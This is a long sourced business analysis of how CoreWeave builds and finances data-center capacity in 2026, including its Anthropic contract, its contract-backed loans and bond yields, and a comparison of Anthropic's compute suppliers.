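CoreWeave needed a building, electricity, chips and money before it could supply Anthropic with machines. On CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* in November 2025, Intrator told analysts that the company works deal by deal and has all four "spoken for" when it signs a customer. If it followed that rule with Anthropic, it had reserved sites by April. But a reserved site may still have no building on it, and CoreWeave depends on several other companies to turn it into a working cluster.

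### From a site to a powered building

CoreWeave usually leases space from a data center developer, which finds the land, obtains permits and puts up the building. The developer and the local government control this first stage, which is delayed when permits take longer than expected or residents object. On CoreWeave's August 2026 call, Intrator acknowledged that some communities had introduced moratoriums on data centers. He expected these to change where companies build but not to reduce demand for computing, and said they did not affect CoreWeave's targets.

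The local utility controls the grid connection. It has to check whether the network can carry the extra load, and it may need to build a substation or new lines before connecting the site. A developer or tenant can pay for these upgrades but usually can't do the work. A large transformer can take more than a year to arrive.

Meanwhile, the developer's contractors fit out the building with switchgear, backup generators and cooling. Recent Nvidia racks, the cabinets that hold the chips, draw more than 100 kilowatts each. Air can't easily carry away that much heat, so pumps push liquid through metal plates on top of the chips. A shortage of electricians, a late generator or a leaking pipe can delay the building even if the utility is ready to supply power.

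People in the industry call a finished building with electricity a "powered shell". In November 2025 Intrator said that CoreWeave's difficulty was getting powered shells, and that power would be ample for the next couple of years. But CoreWeave's annual report for 2025 lists insufficient power first among the company's risks, and Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, also called power "still the bottleneck". Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as available power, since CoreWeave can't use spare electricity at a power station until a utility and a builder have brought it to the racks.

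CoreWeave has begun developing some sites itself, including in Kenilworth, New Jersey, and Lancaster, Pennsylvania. In August it expected the first to come online later in the year. Developing its own sites gives CoreWeave more control over contractors and earlier warning of shortages, but it still depends on the same utilities and equipment makers.

### From chips to a paying customer

CoreWeave tries to have the chips ready at about the same time as the building. Nvidia and the manufacturers that assemble its chips into servers control the delivery date. Servers also need memory, storage and network equipment, and one missing component can delay a whole shipment. In 2026 CoreWeave signed a multi-year deal with Solidigm for priority access to solid-state drives. If servers arrive early, CoreWeave has money tied up in machines it can't plug in.

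CoreWeave does most of the installation. Technicians put the racks in place, connect them to power and coolant, and run cables between them. They test each machine, then each rack, and finally the network that joins the racks. A large cluster has thousands of cables, and a fault in one may show up only when all the GPUs exchange data at once. Finding and replacing weak parts can add days or weeks.

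The customer controls the last step if its contract includes an acceptance test. Global Data Center Hub listed energized power, installed racks and customer acceptance as the conditions for turning backlog into revenue. The customer's engineers can also cause delays, for example if their software needs changes to run well on a new type of chip.

### Why the machines arrive in phases

Data center capacity rarely becomes ready all at once. Builders complete one data hall while still working on the next, utilities can raise the power supply in stages, and chips arrive in successive shipments. CoreWeave's data center costs begin before a customer pays anything, so it hands over each block of capacity once that block passes its tests, which lets it start earning sooner than if it waited for the whole order.

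Customers also have reason to want each block early. Vaughan reported in *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* that Anthropic was pressing its partners to speed up $530 billion of data center leases because every server it plugs in sooner could be very profitable. Those leases are separate from the CoreWeave agreement, but the same reasoning applies to rented machines.

Phased delivery suits inference better than training, which may have to wait until several blocks of capacity are ready. Anthropic was short of capacity for its paying users in April, so even a small first delivery was useful.

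Revenue can lag behind active power by several months. CoreWeave added nearly 500 megawatts of active power in the second quarter of 2026, including more than 300 in June. Active power grew by nearly half that quarter, but revenue grew by only 24 per cent. Agrawal explained that much of the equipment for the June power would go into service early in the third quarter. "Active" power can therefore include halls where technicians are still installing machines. In the third quarter, active power grew by about 13 per cent and revenue by 42 per cent, partly because prices rose.

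### The delay of 2025

CoreWeave cut its forecasts in November 2025 because one developer was late with a powered shell. Intrator would not name the developer, even when an analyst asked whether the delay involved Core Scientific, a landlord that CoreWeave had just failed to buy. He said the problem was at one of CoreWeave's 41 data centers.

Gerut (2025), in *CoreWeave’s earnings report highlights $56 billion in contracted revenue*, compared the new forecasts with those from the previous quarter.

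| Forecast for 2025 | Before the delay | After the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.15–5.35 billion | $5.05–5.15 billion |
| Capital spending | $20–23 billion | $12–14 billion |

The midpoint of the revenue forecast fell by only $150 million, or about 3 per cent, because the delay affected just the end of the year. CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 was a little over $8 million per megawatt, so $150 million is roughly what 75 megawatts would earn in a quarter.

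CoreWeave's capital spending forecast fell by about 40 per cent, mostly because the company counts equipment as capital spending only when it goes into service. Until then it reports the equipment as "construction in progress", which had risen by $2.8 billion in three months to $6.9 billion. CoreWeave had much of the hardware but was waiting for space to install it.

The customer agreed to a later delivery schedule and a later end date, so it kept the full length of its contract and CoreWeave kept the full price. As with the milder delay in the invented contract above, the revenue moves to a later year but isn't lost. Intrator presented the customer's decision as evidence of how much it valued CoreWeave's service. The shortage explains the decision at least as well, because a customer that left would have had to find the same capacity elsewhere. Anthropic might be less patient, since it has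 warned that it may end its contract with Lambda over a missed lease deadline.

Intrator also argued that delays would matter less as CoreWeave grew. The company had about 590 megawatts running at the time, so a late block of 200 or 300 megawatts would make a big difference. With 2.9 gigawatts running, he said, a 100-megawatt building delivered a week or two late would hardly affect the results. This is a fair point about CoreWeave's total revenue, but a customer whose entire first phase is in the late building would still have to wait. Intrator said that CoreWeave could move infrastructure from one client to another, but this helps a delayed customer only if suitable machines are free at another site.

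### Contracted and active power

CoreWeave nearly tripled its active power in the year to September 2026.

| End of | Contracted power | Active power | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 2.9 GW | about 0.59 GW | 20% |
| December 2025 | about 3.1 GW | over 0.85 GW | 27% |
| March 2026 | over 3.5 GW | over 1 GW | 29% |
| June 2026 | 3.7 GW | 1.5 GW | 41% |
| September 2026 | over 4.6 GW | over 1.7 GW | 37% |

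The active share fell in the third quarter because CoreWeave signed contracts for more than 900 megawatts while switching on only about 200. At the end of September, it still had about 2.9 gigawatts to switch on.

Some of CoreWeave's contracted power can't serve Anthropic, because Intrator said Anthropic's capacity would be in the United States and more than 1.3 gigawatts of the contracted power is in other countries, including India, Indonesia and Spain. At least about 1.6 gigawatts is still to come in the United States, even if none of the foreign power is active yet. Some of that may be a long way off. CoreWeave said in August that its new 360-megawatt site in Indonesia would begin to come online in about 18 months, which gives some idea of the wait between signing for power and using it.

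CoreWeave aimed to have over 1.85 gigawatts active by the end of 2026. It raised the target to this level in August, from over 1.7 gigawatts, and kept it unchanged in November even though it raised its revenue forecast for the year. Global Data Center Hub concluded that the extra revenue would come from prices and the mix of products rather than more power. If CoreWeave only just met the target, it would switch on about 150 megawatts in the last quarter.

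Its longer-term goal is at least 8 gigawatts by 2030. To reach that by the end of 2030, it would have to add about 1.5 gigawatts a year, compared with about 1.1 gigawatts in the year to September 2026.

### The first Vera Rubin systems

CoreWeave was also introducing a new generation of Nvidia hardware in 2026. In June, CoreWeave and Nvidia announced that they had started up and validated the first Vera Rubin NVL72 on CoreWeave's cloud (Albertson, 2026, *Computing architecture redefined*). The NVL72 is a single rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors that prepare and coordinate the work. Links inside the rack carry 260 terabytes of data per second, so the GPUs can work together almost like one large chip.

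Even the smallest likely Anthropic order, at about 40 megawatts, could fill a few hundred racks, and CoreWeave has to get the network between racks working before it can run training jobs across them. It brought multi-rack Vera Rubin systems online in the third quarter. The platform was available in CoreWeave's cloud by 1 October, according to *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026). CoreWeave therefore took about four months to go from one validated rack to a product on sale.

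If Anthropic's order includes Vera Rubin chips, those chips were unlikely to be running at scale before the autumn. CoreWeave could have supplied older chips sooner because it already knew how to install them in large numbers, but it was largely sold out of those too.

Agrawal said in August that several customers wanted each GPU CoreWeave brought online, and that the company favored strategically important deals, including those with new customers. Anthropic's deal fits that description. CoreWeave was also using some machines for its managed inference service, in which customers pay it to run AI models for them instead of renting a cluster. It expected this service to reach at least $250 million in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. That would take only about 25 megawatts at the rate its backlog implies, about $10 million per megawatt a year.

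### Could CoreWeave deliver before 2027?

Ed Zitron, a technology writer and prominent critic of AI companies' finances, objected on the day of the announcement that CoreWeave could not serve the contract before 2027. CoreWeave's statements partly supported him. In November 2025 it had more than a gigawatt of contracted capacity left to sell, but expected most of it to come online over the next 12 to 24 months, which runs to late 2027. Quartr's *CoreWeave (CRWV) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026) described the company as "largely sold out for 2026 capacity" in May, and in August Intrator called its near-term capacity "effectively sold out".

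These statements don't rule out a delivery to Anthropic in 2026. Both came after Anthropic had signed, so the capacity CoreWeave had sold could include Anthropic's. CoreWeave could also deliver a first phase with only a small share of its total power.

CoreWeave then built faster than it had forecast. It passed 1.7 gigawatts by the end of September, three months before the original deadline, and raised its target for the year by about 150 megawatts. At $50 million per megawatt, that increase could support contracts worth about $7.5 billion. Other customers had probably reserved some of this capacity, but a small first block for Anthropic was clearly possible.

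CoreWeave may have had other ways to find machines early. A contract with Nvidia lets it interrupt some of the capacity Nvidia has reserved and resell it to other customers. Agrawal said this was useful for smaller AI companies that wanted short commitments, so it may not have suited a multibillion-dollar order. CoreWeave could also reuse machines whose contracts had ended, but Agrawal said only a very limited part of its fleet was coming up for renewal.

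Zitron's objection was therefore too strong if he meant CoreWeave could deliver nothing in 2026, but he was probably right about most of the capacity. According to a summary of the May call, *CoreWeave, Inc. Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*, CoreWeave expected the substantial majority of its 3.5 gigawatts of contracted power to be online by the end of 2027. It planned to have just over half of that online by the end of 2026, so much of the rest had to come online in 2027.

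### Whether Anthropic's machines were running

No public information shows whether any of the capacity under the April agreement was running by early December 2026. CoreWeave had promised a start "later this year", so it had a few weeks left to meet that deadline.

CoreWeave's backlog figures offer a weak clue. In August Agrawal said that delivery had begun on contracts making up more than half of the $104 billion backlog, and that he expected the share to pass two thirds by the end of the year. The difference is about a sixth of the backlog, or roughly $17 billion, so CoreWeave evidently expected to begin delivering on several billion dollars' worth of contracts in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's could be one of them. Even then, the share would be a poor guide to how much Anthropic had received, because a contract's entire remaining value counts as "commenced" after the first small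 delivery.

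## How CoreWeave finances capacity for customers

CoreWeave pays for chips and installation before a customer owes it anything, then collects the customer's fees over several years. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $9.4 billion in cash on equipment and earned $3.66 billion in revenue. It covers the gap mostly by borrowing. At the end of September, it had nearly $47 billion in debt, including about $17.6 billion in loans against particular customers' contracts.

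### Cash and losses in 2026

CoreWeave's revenue, interest costs and cash shortfall all grew during the year. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reported the loss and interest for the first quarter, Fortune reported them for the second, and EconoTimes reported them for the third. The free cash flow figures come from Global Data Center Hub.

| 2026 | Revenue | Net interest expense | Net loss | Free cash flow |
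|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $2.08 billion | $536 million | $740 million | –$4.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $2.58 billion | $640 million | $626 million | –$5.7 billion |
| Third quarter | $3.66 billion | $846 million | $709 million | –$7.5 billion |

CoreWeave's operations brought in just under $2 billion in cash in the third quarter, but this included a $2.1 billion increase in customer prepayments. Without that increase, operations would have used slightly more cash than they produced. Part of that shortfall is harmless, since customers' unpaid bills grew by $1.7 billion during the quarter, as often happens when sales grow quickly.

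CoreWeave made an operating profit of $207 million in the third quarter, after three straight quarterly operating losses. That profit covered only about a fourth of its interest expense.

### How a loan against a contract works

CoreWeave finances capacity mainly through delayed-draw term loans, which a borrower takes in stages and repays by a fixed date. CoreWeave first sets up a subsidiary to borrow the money. In August 2026, for example, the borrower was CoreWeave Financing DDTL V-V, LLC. The parent company buys the GPUs and sells them to the subsidiary, which borrows to pay for them.

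The subsidiary pledges the chips and its rights under the customer's contract as security for its loans. Either would be weak security alone, because chips lose value as newer ones appear and a take-or-pay customer owes nothing for capacity that CoreWeave never delivers. Together they give lenders a claim on several years of fees and on machines the lenders could rent out or sell if the fees stopped. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025), which represented the lenders on a $2.6 billion loan in July 2025, said the money would buy equipment to serve a long-term agreement with OpenAI.

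The subsidiary draws the money as it buys equipment, so it doesn't pay full interest on billions of dollars it can't use yet. CoreWeave could draw the August loan until December 2026 and paid a fee of 0.5 per cent a year on the unused part. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compared seven of the company's loan agreements, reports that $1.6 billion of the $2.6 billion had been drawn by the end of September. Each draw on that loan can cover at most 70 per cent of the equipment spending on that date. Across the seven loans, the share ranges from 60 to 90 per cent, and CoreWeave has to fund the rest from other sources.

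Once the machines are running, the customer's fees go into the subsidiary's account. The subsidiary pays its lenders interest and principal from that account before the parent can take any surplus. CoreWeave's three oldest loans require quarterly repayments, and two of those adjust the payments to keep the cash expected from contracts at 1.40 times what the subsidiary still owes in interest and principal. The four newer loans follow a monthly schedule fixed at signing.

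Four of the loans also have a "cash trap", which stops the surplus going to the parent and lets lenders keep it if CoreWeave breaches a customer's contract seriously enough for the customer to leave. The parent has also promised to repay most of the loans if the subsidiary can't. The main exception is the $8.5 billion loan of March 2026, whose lenders can claim only the subsidiary's assets.

### The customer's credit and the interest rate

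Lenders charge CoreWeave less when its customer is likely to keep paying. Rating agencies call safer borrowers "investment grade", a rating that Meta has and CoreWeave does not. The interest rate on CoreWeave's loans is SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing in the United States, plus a margin.

| Loan in 2026 | Size | Customers | Loan rating | Margin over SOFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $8.5 billion | Meta | investment grade | 2.25 points |
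| May | $3.1 billion | two, unnamed | below investment grade | 4.50 points |
| August | $2.6 billion | several, including Anthropic according to Bloomberg | below investment grade | 5.50 points |
| December | $4.3 billion | Meta | investment grade expected | 3.00 points |

Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) valued the Meta contracts backing the March loan at $19 billion or more, over twice the loan amount. For the May loan, CoreWeave (2026) said only that both customers were large and below investment grade.

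The customer's credit explains only part of the difference in rates. Meta's contracts supported both the March and December loans, but the December loan's margin was 0.75 percentage points higher. Lenders also charged one percentage point more in August than in May, although the two loans had the same ratings. The contracts behind the August loan were shorter. Global Data Center Hub (2026) noted in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* that the ratings did not reflect the higher price.

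Even so, a strong customer greatly reduces CoreWeave's borrowing costs. Cape Fear Advisors compared those costs with Meta's in *CoreWeave: Meta's Name on the Loan* (2026). Meta's own five-year notes, sold in November, paid 5.85 per cent. CoreWeave expected the December loan to yield 7 to 7.5 per cent, while investors demanded 17.9 per cent on notes that depended on CoreWeave alone.

### Did a loan pay for Anthropic's machines?

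The August loan has the clearest public link to Anthropic. CoreWeave (2026) described the customers only as AI, financial services and technology companies. According to The Energy Mag, Bloomberg had reported earlier that the loan would fund capacity for Anthropic and two trading firms, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading.

No public information shows whether that capacity comes under the April agreement. The contracts behind the loan average about three years, so if the April agreement is among them, it may well be shorter than CoreWeave's usual five years. But the loan could have paid for a separate order, since Anthropic was buying short-term capacity in the third quarter. The May loan could instead be the one that finances the April agreement. CoreWeave closed it five weeks after announcing the Anthropic deal, but blacked out the customers' names in the published loan agreement.

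If the 70 per cent limit applied throughout, the August loan would support about $3.7 billion of equipment. Anthropic's share must be smaller because at least two other customers are involved. CoreWeave could also have used several loans, or its own money, for a single contract.

Anthropic's machines appear to cost more to finance than Meta's. The margin on this loan was 3.25 percentage points higher than on the March loan, which adds $32.5 million a year in interest for every $1 billion borrowed. CoreWeave would have to charge more or accept a lower profit.

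### An invented loan at 7.9 per cent

In November, CoreWeave's management put the average cost of its debt at 7.9 per cent. The hypothetical loan below uses that rate to show how much can go wrong before a contract no longer covers its debt.

A subsidiary buys $1 billion of equipment and borrows $700 million of the cost. It repays the loan in five equal yearly payments of about $175 million, including interest. The customer pays $350 million a year, and electricity, rent and staff cost $105 million, which leaves $245 million. The coverage ratio is $245 million divided by $175 million, or 1.40, where 1.00 would mean the subsidiary had just enough to pay its lenders.

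The first scenario assumes that the machines arrive late but repayments start on time. It also assumes that running costs fall in proportion to the delay, which favors CoreWeave because rent may already be due.

| Start of service | Cash left in year 1 | Coverage in year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| On time | $245 million | 1.40 |
| Three months late | $184 million | 1.05 |
| Six months late | $123 million | 0.70 |

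A six-month delay leaves the subsidiary about $52 million short, and the parent would have to cover that if it had guaranteed the loan. Real loans allow some time for construction. Repayments on the August loan, for instance, don't begin until February 2027. CoreWeave still owes interest in the meantime, which would be about $4.6 million a month if the full $700 million were drawn.

A low renewal price can do similar damage later. If everything arrives on time but the customer's contract lasts only three years, the subsidiary still owes about $312 million when the contract ends. It then has to rent out the same machines for the last two years at whatever price it can get.

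| New price compared with the old | Yearly fees | Coverage in years 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent higher | $385 million | 1.60 |
| Unchanged | $350 million | 1.40 |
| 10 per cent lower | $315 million | 1.20 |
| 20 per cent lower | $280 million | 1.00 |
| 30 per cent lower | $245 million | 0.80 |

Coverage falls faster than the price because the running costs stay the same. The August loan requires coverage of at least 1.35, and in this example a price cut of about 3 per cent would breach that requirement.

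CoreWeave presented the August loan as proof that lenders trust GPUs to hold their value. It can renew the contracts or rent the machines to someone else, subject to conditions in the loan agreement. It also charges more for short commitments. On the November call, management quoted over $40 million per megawatt a year for short-term contracts and $20 million to $25 million for four- and five-year ones. Both are far above the roughly $10 million a year that CoreWeave's backlog implied in May, probably because prices had risen, though the measures may also differ. A three-year customer paying $40 million per megawatt a year would bring in $120 million per megawatt, about as much as a five-year customer paying $25 million a year. CoreWeave could rent out the machines again two years earlier, so a fall in rents after the contract ended would matter much less than in the example.

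### Bond yields above 16 per cent

Loans secured by customer contracts made up less than a third of CoreWeave's new borrowing in the first nine months of 2026. Total debt rose by $25.9 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors traced $14.5 billion of that to ordinary bonds and convertible notes, which investors can exchange for shares. The parent company owes this $14.5 billion, which is not secured by chips or contracts, and used it in part to pay for costs that the contract loans did not cover.

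This kind of borrowing had become very expensive by the autumn. CoreWeave had sold $1.75 billion of notes paying 9.75 per cent around the time of the Anthropic announcement, and their price soon rose to nearly 102 cents on the dollar, according to *CoreWeave Lands Multibillion Anthropic AI Deal, Issues $1.75B Bonds and $3.5B Notes*. On 10 November Wheatley reported that yields on some of CoreWeave's bonds had recently risen above 16 per cent, as investors worried that rising interest rates were making money harder to raise. By 25 November the 9.75 per cent notes were trading near 74 cents.

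A bond's yield rises when its price falls because the payments are fixed. Someone who bought notes with a face value of $1,000 for $740 would receive $97.50 a year and the full $1,000 in 2031, a return of about 17.9 per cent a year. CoreWeave's payments on these notes didn't change, but buyers of any new notes would expect a similar return. If the interest rate on the hypothetical loan above were 17.9 per cent, its yearly payment would rise to about $223 million and its coverage would fall to 1.10, even if every machine were on time.

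Agrawal told analysts in November that CoreWeave did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent through 2027 "at current yields". He also projected less than $5 billion of new parent-level debt of any kind over that period, Dina reported. CoreWeave could still return to the bond market if yields fall. Until then, it has to replace its largest source of new money in 2026, and it has about $11 billion of debt to repay in 2027. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43 to 62 per cent of that debt is outside the contract loans, so customers' fees don't automatically go towards repaying it.

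### Customers as lenders

Customer prepayments, including about $9 billion expected in the three months from November, are meant to fill much of the gap. Management said customers had prepaid on 70 per cent of CoreWeave's deals in 2026, in some cases for the whole contract instead of the usual 15 to 25 per cent.

Global Data Center Hub said prepayments are the cheapest capital CoreWeave can raise, unless CoreWeave gives undisclosed discounts in return. Some discount seems likely, since a customer that pays years early can't use that money in the meantime. Prepayments may still save CoreWeave money if the discount costs less than a loan would.

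The expected $9 billion in prepayments would also cover only roughly three months of CoreWeave's cash shortfall at its third-quarter pace. Without customer advances, the company's free cash flow that quarter would have been about minus $9.6 billion. CoreWeave would therefore need to keep signing customers willing to pay early.

Prepayments also reduce what CoreWeave can borrow, because lenders generally don't count fees the customer has already paid. Suppose the customer in the invented example prepays 20 per cent of its five-year contract, or $350 million. Its later bills fall to $280 million a year, leaving CoreWeave $175 million a year after running costs. To keep coverage at 1.40, the loan would have to shrink from $700 million to about $500 million. The loan and prepayment together would give CoreWeave about $850 million for equipment, only $150 million more than it would have without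 the prepayment.

Customers can sometimes recover their prepayments. Cape Fear Advisors found that OpenAI may cancel an order after a 30-day delay caused by events outside CoreWeave's control, and recover any prepaid fees CoreWeave hasn't yet earned. In the third quarter, CoreWeave moved $1.9 billion of prepayments out of deferred revenue "as contracts became cancellable". It has not disclosed any refund or cancellation. A large refund could be hard to fund because CoreWeave may already have spent much of the prepaid money on construction.

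### Nvidia and other partners

Intrator also expected hardware partners such as Nvidia to supply much of the capital for 2027. Suppliers can help by letting CoreWeave pay for equipment over time. CoreWeave owed $6.9 billion under such arrangements at the end of September, up from $4.2 billion in June, and the parent company is liable for all of it.

Nvidia supports CoreWeave financially as well as selling it chips. It bought $2 billion of new CoreWeave shares in January 2026 and held close to 13 per cent of the company in August, Fortune reported. The two companies had agreed to a $6.3 billion collaboration in 2025. In August 2026 Nvidia announced a plan with the investment firms Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield to mobilize $500 billion for AI infrastructure across the industry, but the plan did not promise funding to CoreWeave.

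CoreWeave is one of Nvidia's large customers, so Nvidia has good reason to help it keep expanding. That makes Nvidia's support more dependable while demand for chips is strong. But the support is weaker evidence that CoreWeave is a sound investment, because Nvidia also profits from selling chips to CoreWeave, while an outside investor would gain only if the company did well. If demand for AI computing fell, Nvidia's sales and the value of its CoreWeave shares would probably fall together.

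Jane Street, another CoreWeave customer, agreed in December to buy $3 billion of shares and rights to shares at $60 a share. Each purchase came with a warrant, a right to buy another share at $95 until 2031. CoreWeave described the $60 price as a 25 per cent premium to the market price of about $48. Cape Fear Advisors estimated in *CoreWeave: Who Borrowed, and Who Pays* (2026) that the warrant was worth $18 to $32, which would put the price of the share itself below the market price.

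The share sale was part of a package of more than $9.5 billion that also included the December loan on Meta's contract, about $650 million from other share sales, and a prepayment of over $1.5 billion from a new customer. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027* that CoreWeave said it now had the money to deliver its existing backlog through 2027. That should include Anthropic's April contract, unless its later phases come after 2027. CoreWeave would still need more financing for new contracts.

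### Can CoreWeave carry the debt?

Critics have doubted that CoreWeave can afford its expansion since at least November 2025, when Fortune reported that bearish analysts saw a risk that its financial commitments would overwhelm it. A year later Dina quoted an analyst who called the company "a structurally challenged business". Axios' *Understanding the surge in CoreWeave's stock* (2026) reported that its adjusted loss in the second quarter was 22 cents per dollar of sales, twice the figure a year earlier. A company with high fixed costs would hope for its losses to shrink relative to sales as it grows.

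Ehsan (2026), in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan*, warned that the contract loans may also leave shareholders last to be paid. Lenders to a subsidiary are paid first from the best customers' fees. Bondholders depend on whatever reaches the parent company, and shareholders come after them. A new low-interest loan can therefore make the rest of CoreWeave's debt riskier.

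Management responds that the debt pays for machines customers have already ordered, and that much of the interest falls due before those machines earn anything. Repayments on the older loans support this, as CoreWeave repaid $1.06 billion on the three oldest in the third quarter, as their terms required. Lenders were also still willing to provide more. They placed more than $8 billion in orders for the December loan, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026).

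CoreWeave's net loss fell from 36 cents per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 19 cents in the third, but it was still higher than the 8 cents recorded in the third quarter of 2025. Interest was 23 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, slightly less than in the first. For the fourth quarter, CoreWeave expected to pay $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in interest, and its forecasts implied adjusted operating income, which excludes share-based pay, of about $750 million to $850 million. Interest would therefore exceed adjusted operating income by around $300 million, compared with $467 million in the third quarter.

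If CoreWeave keeps delivering on time and prices stay high, its operating profit could exceed its interest costs fairly soon. But part of the improvement came from unusually high prices. Management said that after the July increase it raised prices again later in the quarter, by about 10 per cent, and new supply could reverse both increases. CoreWeave would then have less profit to pay the interest on debt it took on when chips were scarce.

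Anthropic could lose capacity if CoreWeave ran out of money, though machines already running would probably stay on because the lenders need Anthropic's fees to get their money back. Later phases would be at greater risk, since they may still need chips that CoreWeave hasn't paid for.

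## Anthropic's compute suppliers, 2025–2026

The CoreWeave contract was one of at least ten large supply agreements that Anthropic announced or signed in about a year. The table combines the original announcements with the more exact terms Anthropic later gave in its prospectus.

| Date | Supplier | Chips | Size | Price | Term and start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Google | TPU | up to 1 million chips, over 1 GW | "tens of billions" of dollars | from 2026 |
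| November 2025 | Fluidstack | not announced | sites in Texas and New York | $50 billion | from 2026 |
| November 2025 | Microsoft | Nvidia | up to 1 GW | $30 billion at first, later at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 |
| April 2026 | Google and Broadcom | TPU | 5 GW | at least $121.3 billion to Google | April 2026 to July 2033, new chips from 2027 |
| April 2026 | CoreWeave | Nvidia | undisclosed | probably $2–13 billion | multi-year, from late 2026 |
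| April 2026 | Amazon | Trainium | up to 5 GW | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| From May 2026 | SpaceX | Nvidia | capacity in Colossus 1 and 2 | up to $45 billion at first, later up to $120.5 billion | from 2026 into 2029 |
| August 2026 | Nscale | presumably Nvidia | a campus in West Virginia | up to $44.6 billion | six years |
| August 2026 | Lambda | Nvidia | about 350 MW | $34.9 billion | six years |
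| By September 2026 | Akamai | probably includes ordinary processors | undisclosed | about $11.6 billion | seven years |

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least the amounts shown, but the SpaceX and Nscale figures are maximums. The CoreWeave range is an estimate based on the company's published totals.

### Google and Amazon: volume over many years

Google and Amazon provide most of Anthropic's long-term compute. When Anthropic announced its Series H funding round, it said its agreement with Google and Broadcom was for five gigawatts and its agreement with Amazon was for up to five. CoreWeave had just over 1.7 gigawatts running for all its customers combined in September.

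Much of this capacity will take years to arrive. Broadcom, which helps Google develop its TPUs, is to supply about 3.5 gigawatts of them between 2027 and 2031, according to the investment site inter.capital. This is presumably part of the five gigawatts.

Both contracts include a "true-up", which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the agreed minimum, as Sean reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). Spread evenly, the minimums come to about $16.5 billion a year for Google and $11.0 billion for Amazon.

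Anthropic would likely pay Amazon far more than the agreed minimum if it took all five gigawatts on offer. CoreWeave's backlog in May implied a price of about $10 million per megawatt a year, and at that rate $110 billion would buy about 1.1 gigawatts for ten years. Trainium capacity may well be cheaper than CoreWeave's Nvidia machines, but it would have to cost less than a quarter as much for $110 billion to cover all five gigawatts.

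### Microsoft and SpaceX: Nvidia chips

Microsoft's agreement gave Anthropic a large supply of Nvidia chips, but not immediately. Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates the original $30 billion commitment to 18 November 2025, when Microsoft and Nvidia also agreed to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic. The minimum-spending period in the prospectus begins in November 2026.

SpaceX could deliver much faster because it already had the machines in Colossus 1 and 2, data centers that its AI business built to train its own models. Under terms first disclosed in May, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to inter.capital. Anthropic kept adding to the order, and Zinner reported that the bill would reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. Three months at that rate would cost about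 $9.3 billion, almost as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter.

### Nscale, Lambda and Akamai

By late summer Anthropic was giving smaller companies unusually large orders for their size. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a six-year contract for capacity in West Virginia. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the contract's yearly value is about 23 times Nscale's revenue.

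Lambda's capacity is in Nueces County, Texas, where the former cryptocurrency miner Hut 8 is developing the data center, according to CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026) put the site at roughly 350 megawatts. Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia*, gave the term as six years. At $35 billion, the deal works out to about $16.7 million per megawatt a year.

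Lambda's price is two thirds higher than the price implied by CoreWeave's backlog in May, but lower than the $20 million to $25 million CoreWeave quoted for four- and five-year contracts in November. This is consistent with the rise in rents over the year, although the companies may measure megawatts differently. It also suggests that Anthropic did well to sign with CoreWeave in April, if it paid close to CoreWeave's usual rate.

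Akamai is best known for storing copies of websites close to their users. It also rents out servers, some with GPUs and some with only ordinary processors (CPUs). CPUs are too slow to run Claude, but they can run the programs it writes, search files and operate web browsers. AI agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks, need plenty of this work done while GPUs compute their next step. Akamai is therefore probably supplying at least some CPUs. The contract averages about $1.66 billion a year, equal to 39 per cent of Akamai's annual revenue.

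### Where CoreWeave fits

CoreWeave's agreement looks small beside most of the others. It is likely worth $2 billion to $13 billion, which is close to Akamai's at best and well below Lambda's. At the rate CoreWeave's backlog implied, even $13 billion would cover about 260 megawatts, a twentieth of Amazon's five gigawatts.

The CoreWeave agreement was more useful than its size suggests because CoreWeave promised to start supplying compute within the year, ahead of the new TPUs. Anthropic had not yet announced its deal with SpaceX in April, so CoreWeave was one of the few ways to get more Nvidia capacity in 2026. The later SpaceX deal was larger and faster.

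Anthropic was still short of capacity in November, even with these suppliers. Patience cited a survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62 per cent of companies using Claude said that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figures were 37 per cent for ChatGPT and 32 per cent for Gemini. Plan allowances are partly a pricing decision, so the survey overstates the physical shortage, but the gap between Claude and its rivals is large.

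### What the $895.4 billion includes

Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases in its amended prospectus of 2 November, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Nearly all of this is for compute and infrastructure. The minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $276.2 billion, or 31 per cent of the total.

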